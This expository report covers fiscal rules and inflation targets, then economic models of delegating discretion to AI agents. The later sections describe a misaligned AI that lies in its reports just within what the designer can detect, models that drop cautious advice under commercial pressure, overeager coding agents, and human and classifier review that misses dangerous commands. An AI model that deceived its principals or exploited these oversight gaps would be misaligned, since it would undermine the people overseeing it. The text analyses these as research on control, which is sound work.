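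Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but cautious countries may also be more willing to adopt rules. Suppose rules have no effect on deficits, and half of all countries are cautious and run deficits of 2% of GDP, while the other half run deficits of 4%. If 80% of the cautious countries and 20% of the others adopt a rule, the average deficit is 2.4% with a rule and 3.6% without one. A useful rule can also appear ineffective if governments adopt rules to reassure lenders when their finances are in trouble.

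Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, try to correct for this using data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. They estimate the probability *p* that a country would adopt the 3% limit, given its past deficits, debt, income, age structure and other characteristics. They then weight each observation without the limit by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the comparison group, a country with a 75% chance of adopting the limit gets a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting makes the group resemble the countries that did adopt the limit.

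Before weighting, the average deficit was 2.7% of GDP with the limit and 3.0% without it, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. After weighting, the gap was 1.5 points. So, judging by the characteristics that Caselli and Wingender measured, the countries that adopted the limit would otherwise have run larger deficits than the rest.

The limit had its greatest effect on the largest deficits. Caselli and Wingender estimate that it moved about 20% of observations to between a deficit of 4.3% and a surplus of 3.3%. Of these, 86% would otherwise have been larger deficits and 14% larger surpluses. The budgets are clustered much less tightly than contracts just below a procurement threshold, so the estimate shows that budgets became less extreme, but not that governments aimed for 3%.

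The weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as voters' dislike of debt. Several countries also adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so Caselli and Wingender have to assume that membership didn't improve those countries' budgets in some other way.

Rules that countries write for themselves have a similar record. Reuter's *National numerical fiscal rules* (2015) studied 23 rules in 11 EU countries from 1994 to 2012. Governments complied in only about half the years, but after a breach, the figure the rule limited tended to move back towards the limit. This movement alone would be weak evidence that the rules had an effect, because an unusually large deficit often shrinks anyway as the economy recovers. But Reuter also finds that fiscal policy changed significantly when countries introduced the rules.

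Other studies are less favourable to fiscal rules. *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (Caselli and Reynaud, 2019) uses data on 142 countries and relies on governments' tendency to copy their neighbours. If a country adopts a rule because its neighbours did, its own prudence is less likely to explain its later deficits. With this method, the link between having a rule and running smaller deficits disappears. The method is imperfect because neighbouring countries also share recessions and booms. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) reviews 30 studies and finds that the apparent restraint is no longer statistically significant after correcting for selection and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

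The selection problem is smaller when a higher authority decides who must follow the rule. Italy's central government imposed a fiscal rule on municipalities in 1999 but exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. *Fiscal rules to tame the political budget cycle* shows that municipalities raised capital spending around elections, but by less if they were subject to the rule. A mayor can't misstate the population as easily as an official can understate a contract's value. But mayors' pay also rises at 5,000 inhabitants, so a simple comparison of towns above and below that threshold could mix the effect of the rule with the effect of higher pay.

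The Italian study gives clearer evidence of restraint than the comparisons between countries. But the national government enforced the rule on the towns studied, so the study is less informative about a national government that has to enforce a limit on itself.

### The general escape clause and the defence clause

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, EU finance ministers activated the Pact's general escape clause, which let every member depart from its normal budget path. The clause stayed active until the end of 2023. The European Fiscal Board later criticised the Commission for relaxing surveillance during 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase to revised Stability*.

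A separate national clause covers exceptional circumstances outside a government's control. In 2025 the European Commission invited members to use it for defence, citing the threat from Russia. Finance ministers approved the first 15 requests on 8 July 2025, according to Tidey (2025). The Commission counted 16 countries that autumn, including Germany, and the Council of the EU's *European defence readiness* gives 18 as of February 2026. Italy joined later, bringing the total to 19 of the EU's 27 members.

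Each country may exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028, but only to cover an increase in defence spending since 2021 (or 2024 for some countries). Social Europe's *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* reports that Estonia's defence spending rose from 2.0% to 3.7% of GDP between 2021 and 2024, while spending in Greece, Bulgaria and Italy fell. A government that claims a need but doesn't raise defence spending therefore may not exceed its path, which makes the clause harder to abuse than one that merely suspends the limit.

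However, governments were already spending under the exception before anyone could fully verify the increase in defence spending. In October 2026, the official defence figures for 2025 and 2026 were still unavailable in the classification that the clause uses.

In June 2026, the Commission also widened the clause, announcing that governments could use it for measures to reduce dependence on fossil fuels, up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% over three years. WAM's *European Commission extends flexibility for spending on energy security* (2026) reports that governments must have decided on the measures after 28 February 2026 and must pay for them with national money, and that the Commission checks each measure.

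Ecofin let Italy use the flexibility clause for defence and energy on the condition that it report to the Commission every April and October. According to Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*, the Commission estimates that full use of the clause would raise Italy's deficit in 2028 by 1.1% of GDP and its debt by 1.3%, compared with the original path. Italy has promised to make up the difference in its next fiscal plan.

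### The position in late 2026

In November 2026, ten EU countries were under an excessive deficit procedure. The Commission took no further steps against eight of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*. The Commission asked the Council to find that the other two, Bulgaria and Hungary, had failed to take effective action. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reports that this could lead to the suspension of some EU funding.

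The Commission forecast a German deficit of 4.1% of GDP for 2026 but didn't open a procedure against Germany. The defence clause accounted for only part of the excess, since the deficit would still be 3.3% without the extra defence spending, according to Il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione*. The Commission accepted that Germany didn't meet the deficit criterion but put off a decision until spring, because the remaining excess was small and the forecast uncertain. An EU official said that a country already under a procedure can't use the defence clause to get out of it, so opening one too early could do lasting harm.

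Since a reform in 2024, the Commission has judged budgets mainly by whether spending grows faster than an agreed path. In November 2026 it found France's draft budget compliant, even though France was under a deficit procedure, because France was keeping to its path back from a large deficit. It also warned the Netherlands, whose finances it had called solid overall a year earlier, of a material breach for leaving a path that had started from a much safer position. A principal who cares about the final outcome needs to monitor both whether the agent is keeping to the path and how far it still is from the goal.

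### Germany's debt brake

Germany has a stricter limit of its own, the debt brake, which it added to its constitution in 2009. It restricts the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control, but it must also adopt a repayment plan. It suspended the limit for every year from 2020 to 2023.

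In 2021 the German government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority to a climate fund for later years. Opposition members of parliament challenged the transfer in the Federal Constitutional Court, which cancelled it in November 2023. The court required a link between the emergency and the borrowing, and held that the government couldn't store up emergency credit for later years. The ruling left a gap in the budget, and disputes over how to fill such gaps helped to break up the coalition a year later.

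In March 2025, Germany's parliament amended the constitution. Defence and some related security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the borrowing limit, a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection is exempt, and the states may together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. The amendment needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The outgoing Bundestag passed it after the February election, because its supporters would have found a two-thirds majority harder to assemble in the new one.

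The debt brake therefore bound the government until a very large majority agreed to loosen it, which is about as much commitment as a democracy can expect from a fiscal rule. But the new defence exemption narrows what the rule covers and, unlike the EU's defence clause, has no upper limit or end date.

### Inflation bands after 2021

Central banks in the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand aim for inflation of about 2%. Canada and New Zealand have a range of 1% to 3%. The UK has a point target, but the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it. Inflation rose far above 3% in all three countries after the pandemic.

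| Country | First reading above 3% | Peak | Time above 3% before the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | August 2021 | 11.1% (October 2022) | 32 months |
| Canada | April 2021 | 8.1% (June 2022) | 32 months |
| New Zealand | Second quarter of 2021 | 7.3% (second quarter of 2022) | 13 quarters |

A miss of this size doesn't show that the central banks were biased, because a band of one percentage point allows for ordinary forecast errors but not for a pandemic followed by an energy crisis. All three banks raised interest rates sharply. The Bank of England, for example, raised its rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023. Critics in each country argued that their central bank had started too late.

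In the British letters, the Bank explained each miss and said when inflation should return to target, which outsiders could then check. A new letter was due every three months while the miss continued. In November 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, less than half the eventual peak. The Bank's governing body later commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and in 2024 he recommended extensive changes. The letters helped make repeated forecast failures visible, and those failures had some consequences for how the Bank worked, but the duty to write carried no penalty.

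Brazil's central bank also has to write a letter when it misses its inflation target. Through 2024, only inflation over the calendar year counted, so the bank did not have to explain months outside the target band if inflation was back inside by December. Since 2025, it has had to write when inflation is outside the band for six months in a row. This first happened in June 2025, when inflation was above 5% and the upper limit was 4.5%.

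New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 set a harsher penalty, allowing the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly against the inflation target. No governor has lost the job this way. When inflation rose above the original target range of 0–2% in the mid-1990s, the government and the bank widened the range to 0–3%. In November 2022, with inflation above 7%, the government reappointed the governor for another five years.

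It is still unclear whether a band makes the public's expectations less stable than a single figure does. People might infer from a band that the central bank doesn't mind inflation of 2.9%, but a band also lets inflation vary a little without damaging the bank's credibility. Ehrmann compared 20 economies in a 2021 paper and found no type of target that consistently kept expectations steadier than the others. Countries choose their own type of target, so this comparison has the same selection problem as the studies of fiscal rules.

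### Triggers, checks and penalties

The end of an emergency is harder to identify than its beginning. In March 2021, the European Commission proposed that the decision to end the EU's general escape clause should depend mainly on whether output had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Output reached that level by the end of 2021, but the Commission extended the clause through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and the uncertain outlook. The extension may have been sensible, but it shows that a numerical test for ending an exception has little force if the body that applies the test can also replace it.

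A promised schedule for returning to the limit is equally easy to revise. Germany's parliament planned to start repaying its pandemic debt in 2023, but in 2022 it postponed the start to 2028 and extended the repayments to 2058. This was legal because the constitution requires only repayment within a reasonable period.

Outside checks have a better record, at least when the checker is independent of the government. The German court could cancel the €60 billion transfer without the government's agreement. Less powerful bodies may help too. EU countries that had independent fiscal watchdogs before 2011 have complied with the EU's rules about 20 percentage points more often than the others. Some of that gap probably reflects the countries' own prudence, since the first group includes Sweden and Denmark, which might have complied anyway.

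The main weakness of the EU's fiscal rules has been that governments were unwilling to penalize one another. In November 2003, finance ministers refused to step up the excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France. In 2016, they agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action, then set both fines at zero. The 2024 reform replaced a large initial fine with smaller ones of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, in the hope that ministers would be more willing to impose them.

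Scrutiny may work even without fines. Franchino finds in *International oversight* that euro-area governments cut their deficits by an average of 0.46% of GDP when they drafted the budget under the deficit procedure. He argues that the scrutiny is burdensome enough by itself to change their behaviour. These governments had just run large deficits, so a recovery might account for part of the fall.

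Formal penalties seem to affect plans more than results. Reuter (2015), in *Numerical Expenditure Rules*, compared national spending limits from 2000 to 2014.

| | Rules with sanctions or automatic correction | Rules without them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that complied | 94% | 35% |
| Years that complied | 67% | 58% |

Governments that faced a penalty nearly always forecast that they would comply, but they broke the rule in a third of years. They may have had bad luck or written optimistic forecasts to avoid trouble at the planning stage. A principal who approves a plan because its forecasts satisfy the limit therefore also has to check the results.

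## Economic models of discretion for AI agents

Economists have begun to apply delegation theory to AI systems. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) cites more than six papers on AI decision authority, advice and delegation. Nobody has yet tested the models below on AI systems at work.

### When an AI makes people work less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority by having an AI investigate projects in the principal's place. The AI has some chance of learning which projects are good, at no extra cost, and it always picks the best one for the principal. The principal decides whether the AI or an employee makes the final decision.

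As in the original model, the employee has less reason to look for good projects when he lacks the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Suppose each side's favourite project is worth 1 to that side. The employee's favourite is worth 0.8 to the principal, and hers is worth 0.5 to him. If the employee's effort reduces his payoff by half the square of his chance of learning, the formulas give these results.

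| Chance that the AI learns | Employee's chance, AI in charge | Principal's payoff | Employee's chance, employee in charge | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.69 | 85% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.73 | 70% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 55% | 0.85 |

An AI that succeeds 30% of the time leaves the principal worse off than having no AI, whether or not the AI has authority. To leave the principal better off, it must succeed more than 75% of the time if it has authority and more than 80% of the time if it doesn't.

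Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available. If her employee keeps the final say, she may even want an AI biased toward projects he dislikes, because he will then put in more effort to avoid depending on it. She gains from this only if the bias hurts him sufficiently more than it hurts her.

These conclusions depend on how much people cut their effort when they expect someone or something else to search. The example favours the employee by assuming that they always find the answer when there is no AI. In the Zurich card game, agents who expected the principal to search more cut their own effort much less than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. If employees cut their effort as little in response to software, a principal has little reason to choose a worse system.

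### Limiting how many cases an AI can influence

The AI in that model serves the principal perfectly. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) instead study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned. An aligned AI tells her the truth, and a misaligned one does her as much harm as it can without being caught.

The designer decides which patients to treat. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who needs the treatment and loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't. She knows from past data what share of patients need it. She gives the AI a new attribute that divides the patients into groups, and the AI reports what share of each group needs treatment. She then treats every group in which the reported share is at least half. A misaligned AI can lie about the groups, but its report has to match the overall share she already knows.

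Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of it needs treatment. That would be at least 49.5% of all patients, which contradicts the known 25%. The AI can therefore affect treatment only for the 1%, and the designer gains or loses at most 0.01 per patient in the population.

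If 50% of patients need treatment, this check no longer protects the larger group. The AI can report that nobody in the 1% needs treatment and that slightly more than half of the 99% do, so the designer treats 99% of patients. Her net loss is still at most 0.01, because nearly half of the patients she treats benefit.

A more even split is much more dangerous. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can report that none of them need it but two-thirds of the other 60% do, which matches the known total of 40%. The designer then treats 60% of patients, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

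She can avoid this trap by choosing an attribute that isolates just under 20% of patients. The AI then can't claim that half of the remaining patients need treatment, because that half would make up more than 40% of the population.

| Attribute the designer provides | Payoff in the best case | Payoff in the worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
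| Isolates just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang show that the middle option matters only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the designer should provide a fully useful attribute if the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, and otherwise provide nothing. A hospital with several patient groups in the middle range should first restrict the AI for the group whose share needing treatment is furthest from 50%. For example, it would restrict a group in which 65% need treatment before one in which 52% do.

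This limit applies to the number of cases, not the size of an action. It works even if the AI's aims are the opposite of the designer's, whereas a cap in the standard model relies on the agent wanting roughly what the principal wants. But the calculation uses two extreme cases. Both assume that the attribute predicts need perfectly, with an honest AI in the best case and one that reverses the attribute in the worst. A weaker attribute could do less good and less harm. The protection also depends on past data, so if the share of patients who need treatment has changed, the designer will check reports against the wrong total.

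### Delegating one task or every task

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when an imperfectly aligned AI is good enough to use. Its answer depends on the AI's values, accuracy and reach (the decisions and options open to it).

There is a proof that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only under very strict conditions. If she learned what the agent believes and values, she would have to rank every pair of actions as it does. A single disagreement violates this condition, because one possible decision is a choice between just those two actions.

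Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when there will be none. If the price is between 40 and 60 cents, the agent buys exactly when it will rain. At any other price it does what she would have done anyway, so she should always delegate. The two can still disagree at some prices. At 90 cents, for example, an agent that says 60% refuses a bet she would take if she knew its forecast.

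An agent's access to more options can make up for worse alignment. In another example, the principal can come across three gambles, and the agent can come across the same three plus two better ones. If each is equally likely to come up, she earns 0.67 on average by herself and 1.90 through the agent, so she would gain from delegating even if the agent kept any amount less than 1.23 for itself. Access to more options can also harm her, since some of the extra options may be worse.

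Herrmann and colleagues also propose a score for comparing agents, but it can mislead. In one case it favours paying an adviser $50 to decide whether to open a box of uncertain value. On their figures, the principal would lose about $27 on average by hiring him and nothing by leaving the box shut. The error arises because the score counts the losses he avoids as a benefit, even though his fee made those losses larger.

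### Caps when the bias is uncertain

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, return to the standard model, with an AI as the agent and a bias that the principal doesn't know. The earlier derivation of the cap still works if she replaces *b*² with its average, which is the square of the average bias plus the variance. The best cap is therefore

$$c^*=1-\sqrt{\bar b^{\,2}+\sigma^2}.$$

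Suppose headquarters replaces its manager with an AI whose bias is equally likely to be $1 million or $4 million. The average bias is $2.5 million, but the best cap is about $7.1 million, lower than the $7.5 million that would be best if the bias were known to be $2.5 million. The cap is lower because it depends on the average of the squared biases, which gives the larger bias more weight.

The formula holds if the cap is at least as high as every possible bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under this condition, headquarters gains nothing by offering a menu of permitted sets. A more biased system would choose a higher cap, but headquarters would want it to have a lower one. The formula also requires probabilities for the bias, so a principal without them would need a worst-case rule like the one He and colleagues derive.

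Average bias and variance affect the cap in the same way, but they affect the loss differently. The figures below use an average bias of $4 million.

| What headquarters knows about the bias | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is $4 million | $6.0 million | 0.0747 |
| It is $3 million or $5 million, with equal chances | $5.9 million | 0.0726 |
| The same, but headquarters learns which before setting the cap | $7.0 million or $5.0 million | 0.0687 |

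The second row has a smaller loss than the first, even though its uncertainty is greater. The cap limits the damage if the bias is large, and headquarters gets the full benefit if the bias is small. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a narrow spread of possible biases, and conclude that more interpretability can make the principal worse off. That is true when she compares two systems with the same average bias. It does not mean that she can lose by studying the system she has, as the third row shows.

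For symmetric spreads, Bergemann and colleagues also find that lowering the average bias makes it more valuable to reduce uncertainty. A better-aligned system gets a higher cap, so an unexpectedly large bias can do more damage.

A principal may also set the cap according to how well a system does in an evaluation. In this model, capability is the highest action a system can carry out. Suppose a system that can handle $6 million has a bias of $2.6 million, and one that can handle $10 million has a bias of $1 million. The second should get more freedom, with a cap of $9 million. A system can't pass a test that exceeds its capability, so headquarters can safely raise the cap for good results. It then does as well as if it knew each system's bias.

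Now suppose more capable systems are more biased. A system that can handle $8 million has a bias of $2.2 million, and one that can handle $10 million has a bias of $3 million. Headquarters would like to cap the first at $7.8 million and the second at $7 million. But an evaluation may understate what a system can do, so headquarters can't rely on a rule that gives more freedom for worse results. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case a single cap for all systems is best and evaluating them has no benefit.

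### Whether a language model has a bias

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer two interpretations. In one, training gives a model real goals, though nobody can read them directly. In the other, "preferences" is shorthand for choices consistent enough that the model seems to be pursuing a goal.

The evidence that AI models have consistent preferences is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single ranking to each model's answers in each of four subject areas. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average, but the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that small changes in context could substantially alter the preferences a model expressed. According to *AI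 Revealed Preferences* (2026), Buchanan and Foster found that models were risk-averse in economic tasks, but to very different degrees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating such tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system rather than proof of a stable utility function.

A model that acts for someone may also misjudge what that person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function fitted the answers. A system that relied on these judgments could depart from its principal's wishes even if it had no aims of its own.

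The cap formula still works despite some of this inconsistency. If a system's bias varies from one prompt to the next but is unrelated to the state, headquarters can treat the variation as part of σ² and choose the cap in the same way. It needs to know only what the system would choose without a limit, and that the system will choose the cap whenever it would otherwise exceed it. The second condition may fail, because a language model that can't spend $9 million might give up or look for another way to get the same result instead of spending the permitted $7 million. Gaps are riskier still, because headquarters would have to predict which side of the gap the system will choose.

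### When the AI writes the list of options

An AI that draws up a shortlist for a manager to approve reverses the usual roles in delegation. If there are 50 workable plans and the AI shows the manager three, any plan he picks from the list is one the AI selected. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority this way while managers keep formal sign-off.

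An AI can also influence a decision before there is a list. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a system that defines a stand-in measure for need, merit or creditworthiness, and so helps determine which possibilities an institution recognises. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) says that people may defer to a system because they think it is more competent than they are, even if nobody has given it authority.

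Park tested how far pressure can shift a model's recommendations. Each of 20 business scenarios offered a cautious option and one that favoured the company's interests. In one scenario, the company could halt food production or continue while contamination was rising but still within legal limits. Park first found the cases in which a model normally preferred the cautious option, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis.

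| Model | Share of cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% |

The two Llama figures cover different sets of scenarios, because the untrained version preferred the cautious option in only half of them. All four models are small and predate the current generation. A low figure may also be desirable, since a company might want an adviser that won't recommend selling contaminated food when money is short. The results show that a company's choice of supplier affects which recommendations its managers see, but real authority depends on how often managers follow those recommendations, which the results don't show.

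*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes that human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. A manager who can do all of this may still not know which options the AI left out. He would need another source of options, such as a colleague or a second system that hasn't seen the first one's proposals.

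### Data that could test the models

Researchers can measure an AI system's bias more directly than an official's because they can run the system many times on the same case, changing only the limit on its discretion. They can also test it on cases for which the principal has already said what she would choose.

Researchers could test the cap formula by first letting a system make several hundred spending decisions without a limit. The average squared gap between its choices and the principal's would give a predicted best cap, provided that the gaps are unrelated to the state and the other assumptions roughly hold. The researchers could then run new cases under several caps and see whether the loss is smallest near the predicted one. They would also need to check that a system that chooses $4 million under a $7 million cap still does so under a $9 million cap. If the cap changes choices well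 below it, the model doesn't describe the system. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker systems would show whether bias falls with capability, and therefore whether evaluations help to set the cap.

Testing Athey, Bryan and Gans's model requires an experiment on people. An employer could randomly vary the AI's accuracy and who makes the final decision, then record how long employees investigate and what they find. Existing company records would be less informative, because firms probably give AI systems authority where they expect human effort to matter least.

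Researchers could test Fudenberg and Liang's limit on harm by training a model to give misleading advice about cases with known outcomes and checking whether the harm stays within the limit. This test wouldn't measure how likely an ordinary system is to be misaligned, and the designer's choice depends on that probability.

To measure real authority, *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) suggests recording whether employees can act on AI recommendations themselves, who receives the system's output and how the organisation settles disagreements. These mostly measure formal rights. A more direct test would take shortlists written by an AI and, in a random half of cases, add an option that the AI left out but independent experts consider better than those listed. If managers often choose the added option, the AI's choice of what to list was determining the result in the other half.

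## Sizing the tolerance band of an AI executor

An *AI executor* is an AI system that carries out an approved plan and may change parts of it within limits. Its *tolerance band* is the range around a planned value within which it may deviate without asking. Suppose a company approves a plan to move its customer records to a new database and has an AI executor carry it out. One step is budgeted at $10,000, but once work begins the system may find that the step needs $11,500, or only $9,000. Delegation theory suggests how wide the band should be. The band widths and losses below are calculated from the standard model, and nobody has measured them on an AI system.

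### The band for one step

We measure every deviation as a percentage of the planned cost. Let the justified deviation, θ, be the one the principal would choose if she knew the facts, and suppose that every value from −*w* to *w* is equally likely. The executor wants θ + *b* or θ − *b* with equal chance, and the principal doesn't know which. She permits any deviation between −*r* and *r*.

An executor with an upward bias reaches the upper limit once θ exceeds *r* − *b*. As with the manager's cap, the best limit is the average of what the principal would want in the cases where it binds:

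$$r=\frac{(r-b)+w}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=w-b.$$

An executor with a downward bias would never choose more than *w* − *b*, so this limit doesn't affect it. A tighter limit would make it underspend even more. The same argument in reverse gives a lower limit of −(*w* − *b*). With *w* = 20% and *b* = 5%, the best range is plus or minus 15%, so the executor may spend between $8,500 and $11,500.

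| Permitted deviation | Average squared miss (in squared percentage points) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 11.5% |
| ±10% | 29.2 | 5.4% |
| ±15% | 20.8 | 4.6% |
| ±20% | 22.9 | 4.8% |
| Unlimited | 25.0 | 5.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from letting the executor deviate at all, and a band of ±10% is worse than no limit. As with the manager's cap, a principal who is unsure how wide to make the band should choose the wider one. This advice assumes that the bias is as small as it is here and that the loss grows with the square of the error.

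The formula requires *w* to be larger than the bias *b*. As *b* approaches *w*, the band shrinks to nothing, and the executor should then keep to the planned cost. The derivation also compares only unbroken ranges, so a set with gaps could conceivably do better.

Now suppose the bias is always upward but its size is unknown. The principal needs only a cap, *c*. For a known bias, the best cap makes (*w* − *c*)² equal to *b*². When the size is unknown, the average of *b*² takes its place, as in the model of Bergemann and colleagues:

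$$c=w-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}.$$

The square root is the root mean square of the bias. If the bias is certainly 5%, the cap is 15%. If it is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the average bias is still 5% but the cap falls to 12.9%. The formula fails if some possible bias is so large that the cap would bind in every state. It therefore requires that the largest possible bias plus the root mean square be at most 2*w*, which here is 40%.

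The two formulas can't simply be combined. If the bias is zero half the time and otherwise 10% in either direction, the best range is ±14.2%, but putting the root mean square bias into the first formula gives a range that is too narrow.

### Poor information and cheap review

So far the executor has known the justified deviation exactly. Suppose instead that two things affect the cost of the step. The volume of data, which the executor can see, changes it by up to 10% either way. A supplier's later decision, which the executor can't foresee, adds or subtracts another 10%. The justified deviation still ranges evenly over ±20%, but the executor's best estimate ranges only over ±10%. The band can't correct for the supplier's decision, so the principal should size it for the executor's estimates. With a bias of 5%, the band should be ±5% instead of ±15%.

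An executor must also know how little it can foresee, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that current models are prone to overconfidence. An overconfident executor overreacts to news in either direction, so it needs both a cap and a floor.

In practice, bias and ignorance can look alike. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager actions, in which the programming agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of, from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Both are reasons to narrow the tolerance band. Better access to facts wouldn't stop the overeager actions, though it might prevent the mistakes.

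Review may work better than any tolerance band. In the audit model, the principal should check requests if a check costs less than the loss from leaving the bias alone. Suppose a 5% miss on this step does $200 of harm and an engineer can find the right figure for $10. The executor should then keep to the planned cost if the justified change is below about 1.1% and ask otherwise. It would ask 94% of the time, and the average loss would be about $10, nearly all of it the cost of review, compared with $167 under the ±15% band. This assumes that the engineer's attention doesn't decline as requests accumulate.

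### How carefully people review

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate alone is little evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A classifier model that checks each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

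The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it credible that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

If a reviewer corrects only a fraction *q* of the misses, a check is worth less than *qb*². With *q* at 13.6%, review is worthwhile only if the engineer in the example costs less than $27 a check, rather than $200. The real threshold is probably lower, because a 5% overspend is harder to notice than a command that wipes a disk. Each extra request also makes the reviewer worse at judging the next, so a principal who wants useful answers about large deviations has reason to let small ones pass.

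People seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, and Anthropic didn't plant bad plans to see whether users caught them. Still, a person can probably judge a whole plan better than the fiftieth command within it.

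Users also grant more discretion as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch for trouble. Part of the change may occur because people who distrust the tool are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

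On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging for a tolerance band that relies on the executor to ask, although Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Interruption protects the user only if she notices the problem in time and can undo what the executor has already done.

There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes that AI agents wrote and established projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44% had no human reviewer on the hosting site GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, another programming agent. The sample is small, and a programmer may have read the code before submitting it.

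### A limit on many small repairs

An executor can stay inside its band on every step and still take the whole plan over budget. Suppose a plan has 40 steps of $1,000 each. The justified deviations are independent and run up to 20% in either direction, and the executor prefers to spend 5% more than is justified. Over the whole plan, the justified deviations largely cancel, leaving a typical total of about $730, but the bias accumulates. Under a 15% cap, the executor overspends by an average of 3.75% a step, or $1,500 over the plan.

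The principal can catch this with a second limit on the running total. If she sets it at $1,460 above the plan, twice the typical justified total, an unbiased executor would exceed it in about 2% of plans and this executor in about half. Once the total reaches the limit, the executor has to ask before making any change that adds to it. A strictly fixed total would cancel the common bias, as in the manager's shared budget, but the last steps would have to make up for whatever went wrong earlier.

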